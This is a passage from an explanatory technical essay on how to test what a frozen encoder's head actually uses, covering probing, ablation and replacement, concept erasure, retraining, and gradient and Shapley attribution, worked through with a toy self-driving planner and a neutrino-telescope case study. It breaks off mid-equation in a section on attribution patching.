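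The toy car shows how much usable information can depend on the probe family. Suppose that shape (a) and shadow (b) vary independently, each is present in half of the scenes, and Z is whether exactly one of them is present. The uncertainty about Z is 1 bit. No linear probe can reduce it, because neither a nor b alone makes Z more likely, and the best linear probe assigns a probability of one half every time. So h contains 0 bits of usable information about Z for linear probes, but 1 bit for a small network with a hidden layer. If the encoder computed Z itself and output it as a fourth feature, linear probes would also get 1 bit, although h would contain no more information in Shannon's sense. Computation can create usable information, which is much of what makes a pretrained encoder useful.

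Choosing a probe family therefore means assuming a kind of head. A linear probe estimates what a linear classifier could get from h, but it reveals little about what a policy that can attend to individual patches could get. *Conditional probing* recommends choosing the family for reasons external to the theory, and for a frozen encoder the obvious choice is a family that matches the head someone intends to build.

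The choice of probe can reverse a ranking of encoders. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares linear probes with probes that learn which patches to attend to, using the same frozen encoders and image-classification benchmark. With linear probes, BYOL scored 74.3 per cent and MAE, which learned by reconstructing hidden patches, scored 67.7. With attentive probes, MAE was slightly ahead, at 75.6 to 75.1. DiT, an image generator, rose from 32.7 with a linear probe to 57.0 with an attentive one. These results give a reason to prefer BYOL for a linear classifier, but not for an attentive head.

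Neither kind of probe is a good proxy for a planner that compares vectors by distance. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, the bolt's position on a scale from 0 to 1 and the room's brightness on a scale from 0 to 100. A linear probe can read the position perfectly. But the distance between two vectors depends almost entirely on brightness, so a planner that minimises distance would mostly match the goal image's brightness. Truong found a related gap in small transformers. Measurements of a partly trained network helped predict how its response to a change in training would compare with the responses at other stages of the same run. But when Truong used the measurements to find networks from other runs that would respond alike, the measurements' apparent advantage was no clearer than a placebo's.

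### High accuracy does not show use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built tasks for which they knew whether a property could help. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the network had to tell whether both began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c according to one of four rules and trained a probe to detect it in the network's vectors. The network solved every version perfectly.

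| Where the researchers inserted c | Could c help with the task? | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In a random half of the strings | No | 90.3% |
| In first strings that began with a | No | 93.6% |
| In all strings that began with a | Partly | 91.1% |
| In both strings whenever the answer was yes | Fully | 100% |

The probe did about as well when c was random noise as when c could partly replace the letter a, so its score doesn't show whether c was useful to the network. Smaller networks encoded less of the irrelevant information, but the probe still beat chance, which is about 50 per cent.

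The researchers found the same with real sentences. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe then read tense from one network's vectors with 82.8 per cent accuracy, against 82.9 for a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. The probe's training and test sentences shared none of the words that determined the label, which rules out simple memorisation. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When a similar network started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. A frozen image encoder likewise passes on whatever information pretraining left in it, whether or not the head's task requires it.

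Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching inside a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black shapes. In the last layers, linear probes could read the total count from a single shape's token with more than 90 per cent accuracy, yet patching these tokens left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate on the shape tokens, but patching those tokens strongly affected the prediction. When the researchers replaced a lone shape's token with the same shape's token from an image with two shapes, the prediction changed from one to two. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the prediction only in the last layers.

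Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still moving the count from the shape tokens to the CLS token, and that this transfer is over by the last layers. They tested one model on 20 pairs of images and trained the probes on about 750. A stronger probe might have found more in the middle layers, but it would not make the last layers' shape tokens affect the prediction, so the mismatch depends partly on the probe in the middle layers but not in the last ones. Similarly, a head that reads only the CLS token can't use information that exists only in the patch tokens, however easily a probe can decode it.

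A probe that succeeds at every layer can't show where a model uses the information. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scored 100 per cent at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, but interventions had their largest effect at one early layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines the features that a probe uses to distinguish true statements from false ones in a language model. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent of the model's outputs, compared with up to 27 per cent for features that mattered to both the probe and the model, and 1 per cent for random features.

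### Low accuracy does not show absence

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested how well probes identify the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. All the probes read the same frozen encoder, SigLIP. Each image was paired with edited copies in which the target had swapped its colour, shape or both with another object, so the scene as a whole contained the same colours and shapes. A probe was scored as correct only if it was right about both images in a pair, which guessing achieves 2.8 per cent of the time.

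A probe on the average of all patch tokens scored 3.5 per cent. A probe that learned which patches to attend to scored 93.5, and one that received only the target's patches scored 99.3. Someone who had tried only the average would have concluded that SigLIP doesn't record which colour goes with which shape.

Simple arithmetic explains the failure. If the target covers M of the N patches and the edit barely affects the others, then

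change in the average ≈ (M/N) × average change in the target's patches.

SigLIP divides an image into 729 patches. If the target covers four of them, a change in the target's tokens moves the average over all patches by only about half a per cent as much, and every other object in the scene also affects that average. When the target appeared alone, all the probes were at least 99.6 per cent accurate. On photographs, where the labels were noisier, the corresponding scores were 4.3 per cent for the average, 17.0 for attention and 33.0 when the probe was given the target's location.

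Averaging can also reveal information that single tokens seem to lack. For one encoder in *SiamJEPA* (2026), a probe classified 68.2 per cent of images correctly from the average of all tokens, but only 1.8 per cent from one random patch token. The researchers had not trained the probe on single tokens, so a probe trained on them might have done better.

The choice of layer matters in the same way, as the counting transformer's shape tokens show. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a negative result from a linear probe as weak evidence of absence, because the probe tests only linear decoding at the chosen point. An engineer who suspects that information is missing should try the other tokens the head receives, other ways of combining them and a stronger probe. Comparing the representations of images that differ only in the property also helps. If the representations are identical,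 as they were for the bolt in the caption-trained encoder, no probe or head can recover the property. If they differ slightly, the information is there, but a realistic head may not be able to learn to use it.

### Probing the toy car

Probes for the toy encoder's three features all score 100 per cent, because each only has to copy a, b or c. These scores don't show that the planner ignores colour. They would stay the same if an engineer replaced the planner with one that never brakes, because the probes don't run the planner.

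Now suppose that in every recorded scene an obstacle's shape and its shadow occur together, so that a = b. The engineer trains a linear probe for the shadow, with the output

s = w₁a + w₂b.

Any weights that add up to 1 give the right answer in every scene, so the probe gets a perfect held-out score whether it reads only the shadow (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), only the shape (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) or half of each. A more powerful probe has the same problem, because the labels for "shape" and "shadow" are identical. Conditional probing doesn't help, since b adds nothing once the probe has a. When an obstacle stands in the road on an overcast day, h = (1, 0, c) and the three probes output 0, 1 and 0.5, where the correct answer for the shadow is 0. To find out which probe they have trained, engineers need scenes like this, or scenes with a shadow and no obstacle, such as the shadow of a bridge.

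## Testing what a given head uses: ablation and replacement

A probe never runs the planner, so to learn which features the planner uses, an engineer has to edit h, pass the edited vector to the planner head and see how the output changes. This is easy with a frozen encoder because anyone with access to h can edit it without changing either module's weights.

### Editing the vector and rerunning the head

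The engineer starts by naming the head and a measure of its output, such as whether the planner brakes or where a robot arm reaches. The average error can stay the same while individual outputs change, so both are worth recording.

The first edit removes the feature, which tests whether the head needs it in that scene. The second replaces the feature's value with another, such as one from a scene with a blue obstacle, which tests whether the feature can change the output at all. Researchers who study robot policies inject recorded activations in much the same way. The engineer then multiplies the feature by, say, 0.5 or 2 to see whether the output rises steadily with the feature or gets worse with any departure from the usual value. Because almost any edit changes a head's output a little, the engineer also makes the same edits to other features that are active about as often, as controls.

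If the features come from a sparse autoencoder, its reconstruction error can contaminate the test. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this by adding the error back. Let z be the feature values, D the decoder matrix, ĥ the reconstruction and e = h − ĥ the error. They change z to z′, decode it to ĥ′ and give the head

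h′ = ĥ′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

The edit therefore moves h only along the directions of the chosen features. On frozen vision transformers, suppressing a feature for a bird's markings changed the predicted species as expected. In image segmentation, "sand" or "grass" could be suppressed without affecting the other parts of the scene.

### What to put in the feature's place

A head always needs some value for each input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with one that contains no information about the current image. Write h[f ← v] for the representation with feature f set to v. The effect of the ablation is

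Δ = E[L(g(h[f ← v]), g(h))],

where L measures how far the new output is from the original one and E is the average over images. There are four common choices of v:

| Ablation | Replacement value | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | v = 0 | What does the head do when the value is 0? |
| Mean | v = E[f(x′)], the average over a reference set | What does it do when the value no longer varies? |
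| Resample | v = f(x′), from a randomly chosen image x′ | How much does the output change, on average, with another image's value? |
| Optimal | v = the constant that makes Δ smallest | How well can this head do without information from f? |

Suppose 60 per cent of the toy car's scenes contain an obstacle, always together with its shadow, and let Δ be the share of scenes in which the planner's decision changes. Ablating both a and b then gives a Δ between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the method. Zero ablation gives (0, 0, c), so the planner never brakes and Δ is 60 per cent. Mean ablation gives (0.6, 0.6, c). Since 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1, the planner always brakes, and Δ is the 40 per cent of scenes without an obstacle. If a and b both come from one other scene, the decision changes when exactly one of the two scenes has an obstacle, so Δ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent. Optimal ablation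 uses the best constants, which also make the planner always brake, so Δ is 40 per cent.

An engineer who tested only the scene (1, 1, 1) with mean ablation would see the planner brake as before and might conclude that it needs neither feature. A test therefore has to cover both scenes where the head should act and scenes where it should not.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the current input, or it can "spoof" the head by inserting false information. In the toy car, resampling *a* alone only spoofs. In the 40 per cent of scenes without an obstacle, the borrowed value is 1 with probability 0.6, so the planner brakes unnecessarily in 24 per cent of all scenes. The other three ablations of *a* change no decisions, because *b* still contains everything the planner needs.

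Li and Janson prove that no replacement that is independent of the image can have a smaller Δ than optimal ablation, because a random replacement gives an average of the effects of different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any excess over the optimal Δ must then be due to spoofing. They compared the methods in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences in which it had to name the right one of two people. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the effect of resampling. Most of the effect that the older methods measured in this test apparently didn't come from the loss of information.

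All four methods can give the head a vector unlike any it was trained on. Zero may be far from an ordinary coordinate's usual values, although it is the "off" value for a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A mean or the best constant may be a value that no image produces, such as a mean of 0.6 for a feature that is always 0 or 1. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled choice, because every replacement value occurs naturally. But that value may never occur together with the values left unchanged. For example, resampling only the shadow's value could give the head a shape without its shadow, which never happens in the toy car's recordings.

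Statisticians face this problem in tests that shuffle one variable across a dataset. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of shuffling that creates records of retired children, and finds that restricting the shuffles identifies the important variables much better. For the toy car, a strict restriction would allow only values of a that occur together with the current b. Since a always equals b, nothing would change, and the test would correctly show that a gives the planner no information beyond b.

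The choice of reference images also affects mean replacement and resampling. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these methods delete only information that varies across the chosen set. If every reference scene contains a red obstacle, the average of c is 1, so writing that average into another red scene leaves even the colour head's output unchanged.

An unusual vector doesn't always spoil a test. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls its departure from normal values harmless if it lies in directions that the later computation ignores, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally dormant. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that in the second case an edit can produce exactly the output the researcher predicted through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. No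 one had a general way to tell the two cases apart when the 2025 paper appeared, so the practical safeguard is to repeat the test with a different kind of replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, reruns its main zero-ablation experiments with mean values in place of zeros.

Activation patching between two images that differ in one respect avoids much of the problem. In *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), patched values were better than means or optimal constants for finding the parts of a language model that perform a task. But the benchmark also scored the results by patching, which gave that method an advantage. Patching also requires suitable pairs, which are easy to make for a red and a blue obstacle in a simulator but much harder to make for a vague property such as "an unsafe road".

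### When one feature hides another

With zero as the replacement, the toy car's two heads respond to the scene (1, 1, 1) as follows:

| Features set to 0 | Vector | Planner | Colour head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | Brakes | Red |
| a (shape) | (0, 1, 1) | Brakes | Red |
| b (shadow) | (1, 0, 1) | Brakes | Red |
| a and b | (0, 0, 1) | Doesn't brake | Red |
| c (colour) | (1, 1, 0) | Brakes | Not red |

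Features a and b mask each other, so removing one feature at a time makes both look as irrelevant to the planner as c. Only c is irrelevant to the planner, in this scene and every other, although the colour head depends on it completely.

Replacing values can reveal dependencies that ablation misses. On an empty road, h = (0, 0, 0), and the planner doesn't brake. If the engineer sets either a or b to 1, it brakes. Setting c to 1 still has no effect. So the planner responds to both a and b, but removing one doesn't change its output if the other is still 1.

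Another remedy is to remove features in groups, but there are too many groups to try them all, since a vector of 768 numbers has 294,528 pairs alone. Researchers instead group features that respond to similar inputs, or remove more and more features in order of estimated importance and look for a sudden drop. Shapley values, a form of attribution, average a feature's effect over many combinations. Testing features one at a time takes less computation, but Mueller and colleagues caution that the separate effects may predict the joint effect poorly.

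Some networks also compensate for an ablation while they run, as *The Hydra Effect* documents in language models. The encoder can't compensate for an edit to its final vector h, because it has already finished computing, but a head with many layers, such as a language model, still can.

### Erasing a concept instead of a coordinate

The toy car has one coordinate for colour, but a real encoder may spread information about a property across many directions. Concept erasure tries to remove all the information about that property that a chosen class of readers could use.

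Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. They train a linear classifier to predict the property and then remove the direction it used. If the classifier has a single weight vector w, the projection is

P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²,

so that wᵀPh = 0 for every h and the classifier can no longer tell any two inputs apart. They train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender bias from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent, so the method had hidden the information only from linear readers.

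In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what the language model BERT needs to predict words. They erased a grammatical property from its final vectors, left the word-prediction head unchanged and measured the head's accuracy, which was about 94 per cent before the edit. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
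|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily read where phrases start, but erasing this information did no harm. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure. The result for part of speech is convincing because removing random directions did so little harm. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions would ruin almost any head. In a second control, the researchers supplied the erased property as an extra input and retrained the last layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations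 had removed other information too.

*LEACE* (2023) greatly reduces this collateral damage. Its main theorem is that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the property. An eraser therefore only has to make these averages equal, and LEACE is the one that does so with the smallest average squared change to h:

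r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h]).

The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions correlated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. To erase part of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas INLP removed 360. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses this information, since erasure did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

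The size of an effect also depends on the erasure method. Erasing part of speech from every layer of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with LEACE raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Someone using only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

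Even a perfect linear eraser can give the wrong answer if the property is correlated with the head's task. In a version of the toy car example, 20 per cent of scenes contain an obstacle with its shadow, and half of the obstacles are red. Red scenes always contain an obstacle and other scenes rarely do, so the average vectors differ in a and b as well as in c. LEACE makes the averages equal by changing all three features. For a red obstacle it outputs a = b = 0.2, and the planner doesn't brake, because it brakes only when a + b is at least 1. An engineer would conclude that the planner uses colour, although setting c to 0 would have shown that it doesn't. For an obstacle of another colour, a and b become about 1.09. Among scenes with obstacles, colour can therefore still be read perfectly from a and b, which indicated only the obstacle before the erasure.

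He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. When a property is correlated with a yes-or-no task, any eraser that hides the property from linear readers both overall and within each task class also destroys the linear signal for the task. In chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung, they found that the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE. Their alternative equalises the averages within each task class. In the toy car, it would change only c.

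A null result after linear erasure also has a limit: a planner with several layers may still read the property in a nonlinear way.

### Keeping the head or training a new one

So far the head has stayed fixed. An engineer could instead remove the feature and train a new head on what is left. The two tests measure different quantities. If h⁻ is the representation without the feature and ℓ is the task loss, the cost to the existing head g is

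E[ℓ(g(h⁻))] − E[ℓ(g(h))],

and the cost to a class of heads G is

min over g′ in G of E[ℓ(g′(h⁻))] − min over g′ in G of E[ℓ(g′(h))].

Testing the fixed head shows whether this system needs the feature, while retraining the head without the feature shows whether any head in the class could do without it. Suppose a second planner for the toy car brakes only for shape. It never brakes if a is set to 0, but a new planner trained without a would learn to brake for shadows and do equally well in the recorded scenes. The second planner therefore needs a, although planners in general do not. The colour head needs c, and so would any new colour head, because neither shape nor shadow reveals an obstacle's colour.

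In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in a large set of photographs with their average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on the altered photographs, it reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original loss therefore occurred because the first classifier had not been trained on such images, rather than because information was missing.

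Hooker and colleagues conclude that researchers should retrain before judging whether removed pixels were informative. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) similarly recommends learning a new model after dropping or shuffling a variable, despite the extra computation. Retraining is a good way to find out what the data contain, but it replaces the head whose behaviour the engineer wanted to explain, and the new head may use features the old one ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that scores from the retrained test have a persistent bias related to how blurry an explanation is.

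Retraining can also undo part of an edit's intended effect. *LEACE* describes a classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT's vectors of their biographies. Erasing gender lowered its accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent and reduced the gap between men and women in its rate of correct identifications from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised its accuracy to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158.

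### One neutrino model with two heads

The clearest demonstration that a feature's importance depends on the head comes from physics. IceCube is a neutrino telescope made of light sensors in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT is a transformer that turns the light pulses from one event into a vector of 256 numbers. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, August 2026) compared two heads that read this vector. One predicts the direction the neutrino came from, and the other, the uncertainty head, predicts how far off that prediction is. Neither head has any other input, so no information can bypass an edit to the vector.

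PolarBERT's developers first trained it to predict hidden sensors and the total charge, a measure of an event's brightness. They then trained it further, together with the direction head. Finally, they froze the result and trained the uncertainty head on it. The uncertainty head is a small network trained to predict log(1 + error in degrees).

They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets: 75 per cent for training a sparse autoencoder, 10 per cent for checking its reconstructions, 7 per cent for finding candidate features, 6 per cent for validating them and 2 per cent for the interventions. The autoencoder had 1,024 features, with about 16 active per event, and they chose its settings without physical labels. Replacing h with its reconstruction changed the predicted direction by only 0.65 degrees on average, so a poor autoencoder is unlikely to explain the later results.

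The researchers named a feature only if it passed several tests. It had to separate two kinds of event in the discovery set with an AUC of at least 0.75, then do so again among events matched for pulse count, charge, direction and other possible confounders, and again in the validation set. Most candidates failed. The best feature that passed was a "bright-clean" feature, which responds to events with a lot of light and few pulses of the kind most likely to be noise. Its AUC was 0.911 on the validation set and 0.79 after matching. When the researchers added artificial noise pulses to events and ran them through PolarBERT again, the feature's activation fell, as expected from its label.

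The intervention tests compared each removal with 20 control removals of other features that were active about equally often. Under criteria fixed in advance, an effect counted as causal only if it exceeded a minimum size and was at least two standard deviations from the controls.

| Edit | Direction head: change in error | Uncertainty head: change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bright-clean feature | +0.034° | +0.31 |
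| Remove 194 features that favour clean events | −0.020° | +0.78 |
| Remove 135 features that favour noisy events | −0.008° | −0.085 |

For the direction head, removing the bright-clean feature had about the same effect as removing unrelated features, which raised the error by 0.024 degrees. For the uncertainty head, removing it had a far larger effect than removing the control features. The shift of 0.31 multiplies 1 plus the predicted error by about 1.36, so a prediction of 10 degrees becomes about 14. The increase makes physical sense, since an event that no longer looks bright and clean should be harder to reconstruct.

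To test for redundancy, the researchers also removed whole families of features. This had no effect on the direction head either, so one feature masking another within a family does not fully explain the null result. Writing values from clean events into noisy ones, or the reverse, had no more effect than the controls.

For comparison, replacing the entire vector with its average changed the predicted direction by 56.4 degrees. This is the angle between the old and new predictions, while the 0.034 degrees is the change in the error relative to the true direction. An edit could move many predictions and leave the average error almost unchanged, so the removal test alone doesn't prove that the predictions stayed the same.

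One feature did matter to the direction head. Its average activation rises with an event's charge, but it poorly predicts the brightness of any single event, and it failed the validation tests. Setting it to zero raised the direction error by 15.0 degrees for bright clean events and 10.9 degrees for dim ones. Increasing it also raised the error, so the dose response was V-shaped, with the lowest error at the natural value. The uncertainty head's prediction changed monotonically with the dose.

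Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues take the V shape to mean that the direction head needs this feature near its usual value for the rest of the vector to work, rather than reading it as "more brightness". That is plausible, but the shape is weak evidence for it. Training minimised the head's error at natural values, so raising or lowering any feature the head uses would tend to increase the error. Removing this feature may also mix a loss of information with spoofing.

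To find what else the direction head responds to, the researchers computed its Jacobian for each of 8,000 events. The Jacobian J measures how much each part of the output changes when each of the 256 numbers in h changes slightly. Averaging JᵀJ over the events ranks directions in the representation by the head's sensitivity to them. A single axis accounted for 98 per cent of the total, and the axes from two separate sets of events were only 5.6 degrees apart. Moving h along the sensitive directions changed the predictions. The axis did not match any named feature, with cosine similarities no higher than 0.15.

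The 98 per cent is an average dominated by events to which the head is very sensitive. For the median event, this axis captured none of the head's sensitivity, so it describes only a minority of events well and is not a mechanism that every prediction shares. By contrast, the uncertainty head's main axis captured 77 per cent of that head's sensitivity for the median event.

The dictionary may have missed the features the direction head uses, because it was trained to reconstruct h accurately, not to preserve that head's output. The researchers therefore trained four more dictionaries to preserve the output. Two were trained only for this, and they contained 16 and 11 features that affected the head, but none that detected bright, clean events. The other two were also trained to reconstruct h, and the bright-clean feature reappeared in both, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88. Removing it still had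 no effect on the direction head, and none of the features that did affect the head passed validation for any physical concept.

Results from sparse autoencoders can depend on the random start of training, so the researchers trained the original dictionary four times. A bright-clean feature appeared each time and passed every validation control in three of the four runs. In every run, removing it changed the direction error by at most 0.05 degrees and raised the predicted log error by 0.19 to 0.61. The V-shaped response also appeared in all four. The family results were slightly less stable. In one dictionary, removing the clean family changed the direction head's output by about 10 degrees because the family included a feature that was critical for reconstruction.

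An important limit of this comparison is that the direction head was trained together with PolarBERT before the researchers froze PolarBERT, whereas the uncertainty head was trained on the finished vector. During joint training, PolarBERT may have learned to use brightness and noise in its earlier layers and to output something closer to a finished direction. The direction head would then not need the bright-clean feature, even if that information had already helped determine the direction. So the study shows that this head doesn't rely on the feature in the final vector, but not that a neutrino's direction can be found without information about brightness or noise. A direction head trained on a frozen copy of PolarBERT from before the joint training might well use the feature.

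## Tracing an output back through head and encoder: attribution

Ablating features one at a time requires a new run of the head for each feature, and the dictionary for DINOv2 has 32,000 features. Attribution instead divides a single output among all the features, giving each a score, and the fastest methods need only one backward pass through the head. An engineer can then ablate only the features with the highest scores. But the scores depend on several assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method avoids such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them with the scores.

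Gradients require an output that changes smoothly, so let the toy car's planner now output a braking signal:

p(a, b, c) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab.

When the features are 0 or 1, p is 1 if the old planner would brake and 0 otherwise. The scene to explain is still the red obstacle with its shadow, (1, 1, 1), where p = 1.

### Gradients

The simplest score for a feature is its gradient, the output's rate of change. For the planner,

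∂p/∂a = 1 − b, ∂p/∂b = 1 − a, ∂p/∂c = 0.

At (1, 1, 1), all three gradients are 0. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but here those products are also 0. The gradients are correct, because when b is 1, slightly reducing a doesn't change p. But they don't explain why the car braked, and they make shape and shadow look as irrelevant as colour.

The cause is saturation, meaning the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input and has raised the output from 0 to 1. Gradients therefore fail the minimum requirement they propose, that if an input differs from a baseline in only one feature and the two outputs differ,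 that feature must get a nonzero score.

Gradients are still useful because they take little compute. One forward and one backward pass through the head give the gradient for every feature, whether there are three or 32,000.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to meet their requirement. The method starts from a baseline h′, moves in a straight line to h and averages the gradient along the way:

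IGᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂hᵢ (h′ + α(h − h′)) dα.

The line from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) passes through the points (α, α, α). The gradient for a at each point is 1 − α, which averages 1/2 between α = 0 and α = 1. So a and b each get 1/2, and c gets 0. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the planner's output in this scene and its output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

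In practice, a computer evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 evaluations, which require little compute for a small head but a lot for a language model.

The result depends on the baseline. If 60 per cent of scenes contain an obstacle with its shadow, an engineer might start from the averages a = b = 0.6, where p is 0.84. The scores then fall to 0.08 each, because only 0.16 is left to divide. From a baseline with a shadow but no obstacle, (0, 1, 0), every score is 0, since the planner brakes there too. Each set of scores is correct for its own comparison. The representation of a real empty road is the natural baseline for explaining why the car braked instead of driving on.

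The choice of a straight line also affects the scores. If a rises from 0 to 1 before b does, a gets the whole score and b gets nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. But the line passes through points such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which the toy encoder never outputs, so the scores depend partly on how the planner responds to vectors it would never receive.

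### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them for a head, one adds the features in every possible order, records how much the output changes when each feature arrives, and averages the changes. For n features,

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. Let absent features be 0. In the toy car, whichever of a and b arrives first raises p from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in three of the six orders, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for a, 1/2 for b and 0 for c.

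Removing one feature from the complete scene measures only the change it makes when it is added last, so the single ablations made both a and b look irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over all orders, including those in which a is added before b.

The exact calculation requires the output for all 2ⁿ sets of the n features. The toy car has eight such sets, but a vector of 768 numbers has more than 10²³¹. Researchers therefore sample orders or fit an approximation, though even one order takes n runs of the head.

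Shapley values also require a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, and Sarpong and Commey think this is often the most consequential choice. Suppose again that 60 per cent of scenes contain an obstacle and that its shadow always appears with it. An interventional definition fills in the absent features from a randomly chosen scene, regardless of the present features. The planner's average output with no features present is then 0.6, and adding either a or b first raises it to 1. The scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

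A conditional definition averages the output only over recorded scenes that match the features already added. In the recordings, c = 1 occurs only when there is a red obstacle, so knowing c alone is enough to predict that the planner will brake. Whichever of the three features is added first raises the average from 0.6 to 1, and each gets a credit of 0.13. Colour therefore gets as much credit as shape, although the planner ignores colour.

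The conditional and interventional definitions agree in general only when the features are independent. The conditional definition avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values, but it credits features for being correlated with those the head uses. The interventional definition is better for finding out what a head uses, because every term in its formula is the result of an actual edit to h.

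Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different attributions. Suppose a planner drives at the lower of two speed limits, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁ because it is the lower limit all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each limit because the speed stays at 0 until both limits have been changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

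Even when the two methods agree, very different heads can get the same scores. A stricter planner, with the output ab, brakes only if it receives both shape and shadow. In the scene (1, 1, 1), with zero as the baseline, both methods again give 1/2, 1/2 and 0. So we can't tell from the scores whether either cue is enough or both are necessary. Setting a to 0 distinguishes the two cases, because the original planner still brakes and the stricter one doesn't.

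### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes a separate run for every value it replaces. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the replacements from one gradient. If δ = h′ − h is the difference between the representations of two images, the estimated effect of replacing h with h′ is

Δ̂ = δ · ∇g(h),

and each feature's term in this sum estimates the effect of replacing that feature alone. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, explain that the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of inputs, however many components one wants to test. They give the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a text of 1,024 tokens. Exact patching would need a forward pass for each.

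For the toy car, let the second image show an empty road, so that δ = (−1, −1, −1). The gradient at (1, 1, 1) is 0, so the estimated effect is 0 for every feature. That is correct when only one feature is replaced. The estimate for replacing a and b together is also 0, but the true effect is −1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show how to correct much of this error. By Taylor's theorem,

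true effect = δ · ∇g(h) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

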